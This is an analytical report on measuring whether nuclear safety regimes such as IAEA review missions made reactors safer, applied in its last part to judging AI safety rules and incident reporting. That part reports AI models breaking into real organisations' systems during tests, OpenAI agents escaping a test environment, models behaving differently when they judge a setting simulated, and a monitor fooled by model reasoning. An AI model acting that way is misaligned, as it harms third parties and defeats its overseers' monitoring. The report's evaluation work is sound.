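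Japan stated in its 2010 national report that it had implemented the Convention. In *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, Hibbs (2015) judges that it had not, particularly in the independence of its regulator and the siting of its plants. Both safety bodies were still in place when the tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, and Japan replaced them with a single independent regulator only in September 2012. A better regulator might still have underestimated the tsunami, so earlier reform might not have prevented the accident.

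Japan had almost certainly answered the American survey too, since the countries that did not answer had at most 33 reactors between them and Japan alone had 54. Its answers are confidential, but a country can sincerely value the Convention and still fail to meet its standards.

### From single cases to the whole regime

Bohunice and Kozloduy support the claim that international review helped make some reactors safer. They cannot show how much it did for the average reactor, because they are unusual in ways that favour a large effect. Bohunice V1 started with a calculated core damage frequency about 30 times the recent American average of 50 per million reactor-years. Its government wanted to join the European Union, and foreign donors were paying for safety across the region. A review mission to a well-run plant in a rich country has much less to fix and lacks these political and financial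 advantages.

The available cases are also a biased sample, because researchers tend to trace large, well-documented changes, and recommendations that officials quietly ignored leave few documents. The confidentiality of review meetings adds to this bias. Hibbs thinks the Convention may well have raised safety standards worldwide but that its success "can't really be quantified".

A random sample would be more informative than another famous case. The IAEA had carried out 155 plant review missions by the end of 2009, according to GAO. Researchers could draw recommendations from them at random and trace each one, including those that changed nothing. If 8 of 20 had caused a change that the plant would not otherwise have made, the estimated success rate would be 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 19 to 64 per cent. That estimate would be rough, but far more precise than any based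 on accident counts. Researchers could then calculate how much each success changed core damage frequency, to see whether the missions had reduced serious risks or mostly small ones.

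## Comparisons that could separate the regime from chance and other causes

Tracing decisions at Bohunice or Kozloduy can show that outside pressure changed particular reactors, but not how much safer the regime made the average reactor. Estimating that average effect requires comparing plants that were more exposed to the regime with plants that were less exposed but otherwise similar in ways that affect safety. This is feasible for review missions, which reach different plants at different times, but close to impossible for the Convention on Nuclear Safety, because nearly every state with reactors has joined it.

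### Other causes of safer reactors

A confounder is another cause that changed along with the regime and could explain the same change in safety. The main ones are below.

| Confounder | When | Likely effect on the accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| National reforms after accidents | after 1979, 1986 and 2011 | down |
| Operators' own peer review | from 1979 in the United States, from 1989 worldwide | down |
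| Better equipment | gradual | down |
| Accumulated experience | throughout | down |
| Retirement of early designs | mostly from the 1980s to the 2000s | down |
| Ageing of the remaining plants | mostly since 2000 | up |
| Market liberalisation | from the 1990s | disputed |
| Shift of the fleet to Asia | mostly since 2000 | unclear |

Most of these causes lower the accident rate, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the regime's effect. Ageing could instead raise the rate and hide a real benefit. The shift to Asia could raise or lower it, because the new plants have more modern designs but some of their operators and regulators have less experience. Reactor supply is also shifting, and *The US Role in Global Nuclear Energy Market*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that designs from newer suppliers bring their own safety risks.

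The timing of safety improvements alone cannot separate the regime's effect from these other causes. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, the IAEA, national regulators, operators and independent commissions all opened formal reviews after each major accident. If plants improved in the following decade, any of those reviews could be the reason.

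National regulation is probably the most important confounder. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) found that new American requirements multiplied from about 1970, nearly a decade before Three Mile Island. Reactors that had longer licensing reviews later reported fewer safety events. Those reactors also tended to be newer, which might explain part of the difference. But if the reviews caused even some of the difference, domestic rules were making plants safer before most of the international regime existed.

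The regime's effects are also hard to separate from those of learning. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) reports that nuclear plants worldwide have run more reliably since the 1970s, but that large differences between countries have persisted. Reliability differs from safety, though many of the same faults reduce both. The improvement began before the first IAEA plant missions in 1983, and countries under the same treaty still perform very differently, so national causes must matter a great deal.

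### Why comparing members with non-members fails

Too few states with reactors are outside the Convention to compare members with non-members. Even with more non-members, the comparison would mislead, because states choose which treaties to join.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) illustrate the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals did any harm. She compares the number of concert mistakes in her own district, which cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, with the number in a district that did not cut them. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestra may have switched to easier music.

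States can make compliance easy by signing treaties that require little they were not already doing. Downs and colleagues therefore judge a treaty's depth by how much it requires beyond what its members would have done without it. Full compliance with a shallow treaty is no evidence that the treaty had an effect.

They also argue that deep treaties need enforcement. In their model of two states with tariffs of 100 per cent, a 5 per cent cut holds if each state would punish cheating for two periods, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has no sanctions, so by this argument it is probably shallow.

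The argument applies only partly to reactors, because a state that improves its own reactors keeps much of the benefit, while a tariff cut is a concession to trading partners. Lack of money or expertise may be a bigger obstacle than the temptation to cheat. If so, advice could change what states do without any threat of punishment.

#### Treaties that screen

In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Von Stein (2005) measured this kind of selection for Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. States that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions. The data cover up to 133 states from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of their yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 per cent, a gap that makes the treaty look very effective.

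However, much of the change came before states signed. Starting about four years before they signed, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. After allowing for economic conditions, von Stein could not distinguish the behaviour of states in those four years from that of states that had already signed.

An earlier analysis adjusted for measurable differences between states, such as economic growth, and found that signing lowered the probability of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points. Von Stein also tried to adjust for differences that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy. The method uses separate equations for the decision to sign, the later behaviour of signatories and the later behaviour of non-signatories, and allows their unexplained parts to be correlated. Selection accounted for 31 to 95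 per cent of the treaty's apparent effect. A state in its first year without restrictions was still 13 percentage points less likely to bring them back if it had signed, but the effect almost disappeared after that.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. They also criticised von Stein's method for its strong statistical assumptions, and calculated that selection bias explains little of the gap between the two sets of results. The exact percentages are therefore in doubt, but the timing is harder to dispute because it is visible before any modelling.

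A treaty can cause improvement before a state joins if states have to qualify for membership. The International Monetary Fund generally wanted states to remove restrictions before they signed, and candidates for the European Union closed reactors in order to join. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has no such entry test, so if a state's reactors improved in the years before it ratified, Chernobyl or a change of government is a more likely reason than the coming ratification.

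### A score that depends on an imagined baseline

Another approach is to estimate directly what would have happened without the regime. Helm and Sprinz (1999) did this for European agreements on acid rain, with a score that runs from 0 to 1:

*E* = (*AP* − *NR*) / (*CO* − *NR*)

*AP* is the actual reduction in pollution, *NR* the reduction that would have happened without a regime, and *CO* the reduction under a perfect regime, in which states minimise their joint costs. A score of 0 means the regime changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it achieved as much as a perfect regime would have.

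A 1985 agreement required its members to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent between 1980 and 1993. Across Europe emissions fell by 49 per cent. But Helm and Sprinz estimated that they would have fallen by 41 per cent anyway, more than the agreement asked for, and by 62 per cent under a perfect regime. The score is

*E* = (49 − 41) / (62 − 41) = 0.38

or 0.39 from the unrounded figures. An agreement that looked like a triumph of compliance had achieved about two-fifths of its potential.

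The baseline of 41 per cent came from expert judgments. Research teams in ten countries interviewed experts from government, environmental groups and universities, and Helm and Sprinz averaged their answers with those of a specialist who had long followed the agreements. With the same optimum, a true baseline of 46 per cent would lower the score to 0.19, and one of 36 per cent would raise it to 0.50. Switzerland's estimated potential was only about one percentage point, so an error of one point would change its score by 0.92.

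For reactors the baseline is even less certain. Suppose the average calculated core damage frequency is 50 per million reactor-years and a perfect regime would bring it down to 10. The score is 0.56 if experts believe the frequency would have been 100 without the regime, but only 0.20 if they believe it would have been 60. The people best placed to guess are mostly the regulators and officials who run the regime, and the American survey shows how difficult their answers are to interpret. The score is useful for stating a judgment precisely, but it cannot replace evidence for the baseline. Helm and Sprinz themselves say that better baselines are probably the most pressing need in this kind of research.

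### Comparing plants before and after a mission

Plants that have not yet had a review can supply that evidence. The IAEA cannot send its Operational Safety Review Teams everywhere at once, so at any time some plants have had a mission and others are still to have one. Economists call the method difference-in-differences:

effect = (after − before, at reviewed plants) − (after − before, at plants still waiting)

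The numbers in this example are invented.

| Precursors per 100 reactor-years | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with a mission | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Plants still waiting | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| Estimated effect of the mission | | | −2 |

A before-and-after study of the reviewed plants alone would show a fall of 4. Plants that no team had visited saw half that fall, so something other than the reviews caused that half. Comparing reviewed and unreviewed plants within one country removes the effects of national reforms, changes in reporting rules and other causes that affect every plant equally. It does not remove the effects of causes specific to a plant, such as a new owner or an old reactor vessel, unless the analyst matches plants on them.

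The crucial assumption is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the missions. An analyst can check whether they moved in parallel in earlier years, although that does not guarantee that they would have continued to do so. Several details also matter:

- Plants prepare for missions. Some improvement may come before the team arrives, as it did before states signed Article VIII, so the "before" period should end when the operator learns of the visit.
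- Operators share lessons among their plants. If the waiting plants improve too, the estimated effect will be too small.
- A plant reviewed five years ago is a poor control for one reviewed today, because it may still be improving as a result of its own mission.

The biggest threat to the assumption is that states request the missions, and a government may invite a team to a plant it is proud of or to one that worries it. The best remedy would be for an operator to agree to missions at, say, ten plants and let the IAEA choose the order at random, with every plant still getting its review.

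France would be a good place to try this. One company runs all of its reactors, which belong to a few standard designs, and the country regularly hosts missions. The United States has better public data on precursors but has hosted relatively few missions.

Even a perfect study of this kind would measure only the added effect of a mission. Plants still waiting for a mission also operate under the Convention and the IAEA standards, so any benefit from those would be the same in both groups and the comparison would not detect it.

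#### When reviews follow trouble

Suppose regulators ask for a mission after a bad year. The next year will usually be better even if the mission does nothing, because the first year was bad partly by chance. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

South Texas, a two-reactor plant, had three precursors in 2024. Its only earlier one was in 1993, according to *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). If a foreign team had visited in early 2025, the number of precursors would almost certainly have fallen afterwards, and the team might have taken credit for the drop.

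At the American average of about 0.08 precursors per reactor-year, a plant with two reactors averages 0.16 a year. The chance of two or more in one year is about 1.2 per cent, and plants that have such a year average 2.1 precursors in it. If all plants are equally safe, these plants will average 0.16 again the following year, so a mission sent to them after the bad year would appear to have cut precursors by 92 per cent even if it had no effect.

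In reality, some plants are worse than others and would stay worse, so the fall would be smaller, though still large. A fair comparison needs control plants that had an equally bad year but no mission. Leaving the bad year out of the "before" period also helps, if the earlier record is long enough to show what was normal for the plant.

### More review, more improvement

If missions work, plants that receive more of them should improve more. Medical researchers call this a dose-response relationship. For reactors, the dose could be the number of missions, the size of the team or the number of areas it examined. This comparison can be made among plants that have all had a mission, which is useful in countries where few plants are still waiting for their first.

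This comparison requires that the amount of review a plant receives does not depend on how fast it was going to improve anyway. That is doubtful, because the host and the IAEA agree on the scope in advance, and the IAEA's guidance allows them to tailor it to the plant's request, so an ambitious operator may ask for a fuller review. The number of recommendations is an even worse measure of the amount of review, because teams will find more to recommend at a bad plant, which also has more room to improve.

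The share of recommendations carried out is not much use either. The IAEA studied 35 follow-up missions from 2012 to 2018 and found that operators had resolved, or were making satisfactory progress on, more than 95 per cent of the findings. Because the overall share is so high, it probably varies too little between plants to be related to differences in safety. The analysis also did not compare accidents or precursors at these plants with those elsewhere.

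### Events that a mission should not affect

A mission that examines maintenance and operating procedures should reduce failures caused by poor maintenance and procedures, but not the number of storms that cut off outside power. If both fall by the same proportion after a mission, the likely explanation is milder weather or less reporting, and the decline should not be attributed to the mission. If only the maintenance and procedural failures fall, the case that the mission helped is much stronger.

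American data would allow this split. Hunter reports that inadequate procedures and ineffective systems for correcting known faults were the most likely causes of the inspection findings that added significantly to risk. Only five recent precursors had natural causes, which is far too few for a reliable control.

Because the scope of missions is flexible, an analyst could also compare trends in two areas at the same plant, such as maintenance, which the team reviewed, and fire protection, which it did not. This controls for anything that affects the whole plant, including its age and owner. It assumes that other causes would have changed both areas equally, which would be wrong if the operator requested a review of maintenance because it was already planning to overhaul it. Better management might also spread from the reviewed area to the other, which would make the mission look less effective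 than it was.

### Who holds the data

| Comparison | Data required | Main holders |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and waiting plants | Dates of requests and missions; events at each plant | IAEA, host governments, national regulators |
| Dose and response | Scope, findings and follow-up of each mission; events at each plant | IAEA, operators, national regulators |
| Affected and unaffected events | Areas reviewed; cause of each event | IAEA, national regulators, operators' associations |

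Some of this is public. According to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*, mission reports at first go only to the IAEA, the operator and the regulator, but the restriction ends after 90 days unless the host country objects. Countries that object may well be those with embarrassing reports, so a study based only on published reports could be biased.

Event data are more scattered. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire at the Nuclear Plant* describes how the American regulator counted plant fires from 1987 to 2011 by combining owners' mandatory reports, an industry database and an insurer's records. The regulator found only 3 to 14 fires a year. An outside researcher could obtain the owners' reports but would need permission to use the other two sources. Outside the United States, regulators would often have to supply each plant's event data or do the analysis themselves.

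### A test of the method on American plant sales

Economists have used difference-in-differences to study reactor safety. When American states restructured their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the sold reactors with those that regulated utilities kept, before and after the sales.

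In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) compares reactors that were sold (the median sale was in 2001) with other reactors on four safety measures: unplanned power changes that point to a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation exposure. The analysis controlled for nationwide trends and for differences in technology and size. All four measures improved at the sold reactors relative to the others, although the estimates were imprecise because the events are rare. The sold reactors also generated more electricity, which gave them more opportunity for trouble.

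Hausman argues that the new owners maintained their reactors better because they lost a great deal of money whenever one stopped. She adds that this depends on a strict regulator with the power to shut unsafe plants.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns and found it much smaller and less significant after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. It was not significant when they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only the years before 2008. That is a reason for doubt, since a lasting improvement in management after 2001 should not depend on two years at the end of the decade. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to the criticisms.

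The dispute leaves the benefit of the sales uncertain, but it shows that the method can test claims about reactor safety. The study had a control group and specific measures, and other researchers could find out which years the result depended on. Researchers could use the same method to test whether missions have made reactors safer. This would be harder, because the sales followed changes in state electricity policy, while a mission may follow directly from the condition of a plant.

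### How many reactor-years a comparison needs

Precursors are common enough to make such a study realistic. The United States had 74 from 2015 to 2024. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts the number of reactors now under the regulator's oversight at about 95. With that many reactors, the rate is about 0.08 precursors per reactor-year.

Suppose chance decides which plants get a mission, and the two groups run for equal lengths of time. For 80 per cent power in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, each group needs approximately

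*T* = 7.85 × (λ₀ + λ₁) / (λ₀ − λ₁)²

reactor-years, where λ₀ is the rate without missions and λ₁ the rate with them. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the chosen significance level and power. For a halving, from 0.08 to 0.04, this gives

*T* = 7.85 × 0.12 / 0.0016 = 589

The table applies the formula to other outcomes. The French rate assumes 58 reactors and 700 events a year, which is in the middle of the range Wheatley and colleagues give for events significant for safety.

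| Outcome | Rate per reactor-year | Reactor-years per group to detect a halving | To detect a 20% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important American precursors (at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage) | 0.002 | about 22,000 | about 170,000 |
| All American precursors | 0.08 | about 600 | about 4,400 |
| French events significant for safety | 12 | about 4 | about 30 |

Detecting a halving in the rate of major accidents would take more than 200,000 reactor-years in each period. Counting precursors instead reduces that by a factor of nearly 400. If half of the 95 American reactors had missions and half did not, a study counting precursors would take 12 or 13 years to detect a halving, but more than 90 to detect a 20 per cent fall.

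These figures are minimums. The formula treats precursors as independent, but one faulty generator at the Susquehanna plant in 2024 counted as two precursors because it served both reactors. If every precursor came in such a pair, the study would need twice as many reactor-years. Lasting differences between plants add uncertainty. Without random assignment, the study also needs data from before the missions, so chance affects four counts instead of two. Detecting a halving of the precursor rate would then take about 1,400 reactor-years in each group both before and after the missions.

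If each IAEA mission covers two reactors and its effect lasts five years, it provides 10 reactor-years of data. A randomised study would then need 60 missions to detect a halving of precursors and 440 to detect a 20 per cent fall. A study with a "before" period would need 140 to detect a halving, and the IAEA had completed 155 by the end of 2009, so its programme is about large enough. However, a visit of a few weeks seems unlikely to halve precursors at a well-run plant, and many host countries publish no precursor data. Detecting a smaller, more plausible effect would require counting more common events, like the French ones, most of which are much further from an accident than precursors are.

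### From precursors to catastrophe

Changes in the number of precursors are easier to detect, but a fall in precursors does not necessarily mean a fall in catastrophes. Hausman acknowledges the same limitation in studying the plant sales. The risk of a catastrophe cannot be measured directly, so Hausman assumes that it moves with the study's safety measures.

The two-generator plant used earlier to explain risk models can show how a change in precursors might indicate a change in risk, and where that inference might fail. The plant's calculated core damage frequency is 10.9 per million reactor-years. If a mission led to better maintenance that halved all generator failures, including those with a shared cause, the frequency would fall to 5.3. Precursors from failed generators would also halve, so they would be a good guide to the change in risk.

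If floods also disabled both generators and damaged the core 30 times per million reactor-years, better maintenance would reduce the total only from 40.9 to 35.3, or by 14 per cent, because it would not prevent the flood damage. The same precursor study would still show that generator failures had halved.

Counting precursors can also understate a mission's benefit. If the team noticed the flood risk and persuaded the operator to move the generators uphill, it could remove up to 30 of the 40.9. But at a plant that had never flooded, the number of precursors would hardly change, so the most valuable mission would appear to have achieved nothing. Researchers studying missions therefore need to record what each plant changed and calculate the effect on core damage frequency, including damage caused by floods and earthquakes, as well as count the precursors that followed.

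## What the reactor record implies for judging AI governance

Governments and AI companies have begun to adopt rules against AI catastrophes, and no such catastrophe has happened yet. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) deals with risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If the next ten years also pass without a catastrophe, supporters of such rules will probably say the rules worked. Those ten years would be weaker evidence than the reactor record, which favoured a halving of the accident rate by about 2 to 1 at most.

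### What a quiet decade would show

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 per cent a year without a rule and 1 per cent with it. These numbers are invented, but the method works for any others. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is

- without the rule: 0.98¹⁰ = 0.817
- with the rule: 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904

The quiet decade is 0.904 / 0.817 = 1.11 times as likely if the rule works as if it doesn't. Someone who began 50 per cent confident that the rule works should move to 52.5 per cent, and would need about 295 quiet years to reach odds of 20 to 1.

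| True effect of the rule | Yearly risk | Chance of a quiet decade | Odds compared with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the risk | 0% | 100% | 1.22 to 1 |
| Halves it | 1% | 90% | 1.11 to 1 |
| None | 2% | 82% | 1 to 1 |
| Makes it worse | 3% | 74% | 0.90 to 1 |

A decade without an accident would be very weak evidence for even a perfect rule, and under a harmful rule the chance of an accident-free decade would still be about three in four. The same arithmetic applies to a company's safety framework or an international agreement.

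People who think the risk is much higher could learn more from a quiet decade. If a rule cut the yearly chance from 20 to 10 per cent, a quiet decade would be 3.2 times as likely as it would be without the rule. But it would also be 7.6 times as likely at a constant 2 per cent as at a constant 20 per cent, so it would mainly suggest that the risk was never that high.

A single catastrophe would not prove that a rule had failed either. With the original numbers, exactly one catastrophic year in ten is about 1.8 times as likely if the rule did nothing as if it halved the risk. Someone who had given the rule a 50 per cent chance of working would lower that to 35 per cent. Even if the rule did halve the risk, about one decade in ten would still include at least one catastrophe. Investigators could learn more from the cause. If a company had obeyed the rule and the accident happened in exactly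 the way the rule was supposed to prevent, that would be strong evidence against the rule. An accident at a company that ignored the rule would be evidence about enforcement more than about the rule itself.

### Where AI is harder to judge than a reactor

Reactor analysts disagree about which accidents to count, but they agree on counting them per reactor-year, and AI has no equivalent unit. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a search of 141,006 test runs had found three cases in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems during a test of its hacking ability. Its later report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), adds a fourth case and describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and unrelated tests. The first search gives a rate of about 2 incidents per 100,000 runs. The second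 gives about 0.8 per 100 million transcripts, which is roughly 2,500 times lower, and although both rates are correct, neither is obviously the right one to use.

Counting the incidents raises the same difficulty as counting the three melted cores at Fukushima, which could be one accident or three. One of Anthropic's four incidents consisted of four separate runs that attacked the same target, so the total is either four or seven. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved the question of whether a repeated failure is one incident or many.

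Exchangeability is also a worse assumption for AI than for reactors, because companies replace models within months. The four incidents involved four different models. When Anthropic recreated the situation behind the most serious incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. An average across the three would be too low for the first model and too high for the newer two.

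The newer models were better in this case, but greater abilities could also increase the risk. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every year. The chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 97 per cent over the first five years but only 29 per cent over the next five. A good record from the early years would therefore be almost useless for forecasting the later ones.

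Reactor analysts can also list most of the ways a core can lose cooling. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that no comparable list exists for general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended settings and which can fail in ways that hide the error. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom suspected that current risk models cover so few scenarios that they give only lower bounds on risk.

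Finally, one cause can affect many AI systems at once. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and a configuration mistake had left those tests connected to the internet. The incidents therefore count as closer to one event than four when estimating how often such mistakes happen. Copies of a widely used model also share its faults, whoever runs them. Reactors of one design share faults too, but they have separate crews and sites.

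### Where AI may be easier to judge

AI developers can come close to rerunning an incident many times to see how often it ends badly, which nobody can do with the Three Mile Island accident. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the recorded incidents, sometimes after changing the evidence they saw. One model had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so the good outcome was probably luck. The share of reruns in which it carried on resembles a conditional core damage probability, except that it comes from observed outcomes rather than an engineer's calculation.

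Repeated tests also solve the problem of having too few cases to compare. About 20 runs of each model are enough to distinguish an 80 per cent rate of harmful actions from a 30 per cent rate, with 80 per cent statistical power at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

A model's behaviour in a test may differ from its behaviour in real situations. In Anthropic's reconstruction, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the company was cautious about applying the 30 per cent to real situations. Its tests before release had not indicated misbehaviour this serious. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable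 proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

Developers also log what their systems do, so they can look for incidents that nobody noticed at the time, though searching the logs is harder than keeping them. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, from January 2026, because the company had overlooked a set of transcripts. Even with the full record, one new type of monitor would have missed the most serious incident, because it classified the surroundings as simulated based on the model's written reasoning.

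### Which incidents could serve as precursors

To be as useful as the American reactor precursors, a list of AI incidents needs steady reporting and a known link between the incidents and catastrophe. The table, based on Sidhu and colleagues, compares four definitions of what belongs on such a list.

| Source | What counts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights obligations | No |
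| California's SB 53 | Three kinds of actual harm from the most advanced models; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Only the deception |
| OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | No |
| AI Incident Database, a public archive | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Yes |

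The European reporting duty sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, which should help keep reporting regular. The incidents it covers are only weakly linked to catastrophe. A faulty medical system that kills one patient is a serious incident, but it may be no guide to the danger of losing control of a more capable model. A fall in the European count could therefore mean that fewer patients are being harmed while giving little evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

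California's definition is closer to catastrophe, but very few events will meet it. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environment and hacked another company. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not reach the law's reporting threshold. Under a similar rule, the American nuclear programme would have lost most of its data, because nearly all its accident precursors harmed nobody.

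California's incident reporting is also unlikely to stay consistent. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, want the state to make sure that it receives enough information on serious incidents. That would probably be an improvement, but the number of reports would rise even if AI became no more dangerous. The state could keep its figures comparable over time by continuing to publish a count under the old definition.

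Outsiders will see little of the data. Companies report to California confidentially, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page says they must also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. According to the law firm ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, the state must publish a yearly report on incidents from January 2027, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. Researchers could not use it to compare companies. New York and Illinois have also passed laws with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York uses California's definition, which should at least make those two states' counts comparable.

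The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025, and its monitor finds incidents in news reports. This gives wide coverage, but the count rises when journalists become more interested, a weakness it shares with the reactor accident lists compiled from newspapers. The OECD's definition also does not separate harms that could have become catastrophic from the rest.

Company disclosures such as Anthropic's come closest to real precursors. They include events that did limited damage, and reruns can show how easily each could have gone further. But the number found depends on how hard the company looks, so a company that searches 481 million transcripts will appear worse than one that searches none. Anthropic has given METR, an independent research organisation, broad access to investigate the four incidents. A single inquiry at one company is a good start but cannot establish a trend.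 Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses.

### Risk assessment without a failure history

For reactors, probabilistic safety assessment links a precursor to core damage. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) tried to build an equivalent in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They point out that a neural network, unlike a power plant, does not divide into parts with known failure rates. Their method instead starts from a system's abilities, knowledge and access, and traces how each could harm society. Assessors then place the likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as one for each factor of ten, and record their assumptions.

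Broad probability bands reflect the uncertainty, but they are too coarse to show whether most rules worked. If a rule cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 4 to 2 per cent, the estimate would stay in the same band of 1 to 10 per cent.

Other methods estimate risk numerically, including one reviewed by Jackson and colleagues that multiplies how often attackers try, how likely they are to complete each step and how much damage they would do. It starts with a baseline from historical data, then uses test results and expert judgment to estimate how much AI adds. Most risk models of this kind treat the steps as independent, which is the mistake the early reactor studies made. If an attack has three steps and an AI model has a 10 per cent chance of completing each, its chance of completing all three is 1 in 1,000 if the steps are independent, but 1 in 10 if one underlying ability determines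 success at every step.

Nobody can check estimates of total damage from AI against history, because the catastrophes have not happened and the near misses are badly documented. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead, for instance with trials that measure how much AI helps novices at one step of an attack. They also note that two models may give different estimates of total damage but the same answer about which precaution helps most. A precaution's effect is probably easier to estimate than the overall risk, as is the case for a change to a reactor.

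### What to record before an agreement starts

Britain wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails and promises details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Measuring the Compact's effect will require a record of how things stood before it.

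| Proposed guardrail | What to record before it starts |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | How often current models exceed their limits in a fixed set of tests; how long it takes to stop them |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Days from each incident to its discovery, and from discovery to the report |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Which models outsiders tested, what access they had, and which faults developers then fixed |
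| AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | How well people carry out harmful tasks without AI, and how much current models help |

Some of this data is easy to collect, such as the delay between an incident and its discovery. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August, about seven months later. If the typical delay after 2027 fell to a week, we could measure the change but not yet credit it to the Compact. The data in the last row is more urgent to collect because, as Jackson and colleagues warn, data on attacks carried out without AI will become harder to get as AI spreads into ordinary work.

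The second guardrail makes the others' effects harder to measure, because better reporting would raise the incident count just as the Compact takes effect. The simplest remedy is to start the new reporting rules a year or so before the rest. Companies should also record how many logs they searched and how, so that analysts can tell whether a higher count comes from more incidents or more searching.

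Developers should keep copies of their current models too. Researchers will invent better tests after 2027 and could then run them on the models of 2026, which would partly make up for a poor baseline. Nuclear researchers cannot run new tests on a reactor that closed in 1990.

A baseline must also include what companies and governments already planned to do. Anthropic has tightened its monitoring and its requirements for outside testers, and three American states have passed laws, before any Compact exists. Without a dated record of those plans, supporters could later credit the Compact with changes that were already under way. If companies then received independent checks in random order, those already checked could be compared with those still waiting, as with reactor review missions. The governments involved should say in advance which result would count as failure.

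### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Many critics think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history and collects the main objections. Critics argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, and that software is harder to detect and monitor than uranium. They add that private companies lead AI development, progress is fast, and experts disagree about the dangers of AI.

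Hatz replies that many uses of the comparison do not require the two technologies to be alike. People can draw concepts from nuclear history, learn which approaches failed, and use it to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

Critics of the comparison between reactors and AI are right about any argument that requires the two to be closely similar. Reactor accident rates cannot be used to estimate AI accident rates, and an agency that inspects power plants may be a bad model for one that inspects software. But the argument that accident counts cannot show whether a safety regime worked requires only that catastrophes are rare and that nobody can see what would have happened without the rule, so it would apply equally to dams or aircraft. Most of the differences that critics list, such as faster change and hidden activity,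 make an AI accident record harder to interpret than a reactor one.

Their objection is stronger against proposals to copy the IAEA, which are frequent in the works that Hatz reviewed. Some of those works warn that we can't know how history would have gone otherwise and that the nuclear case is a single example. The reactor accident record doesn't support building an IAEA for AI.
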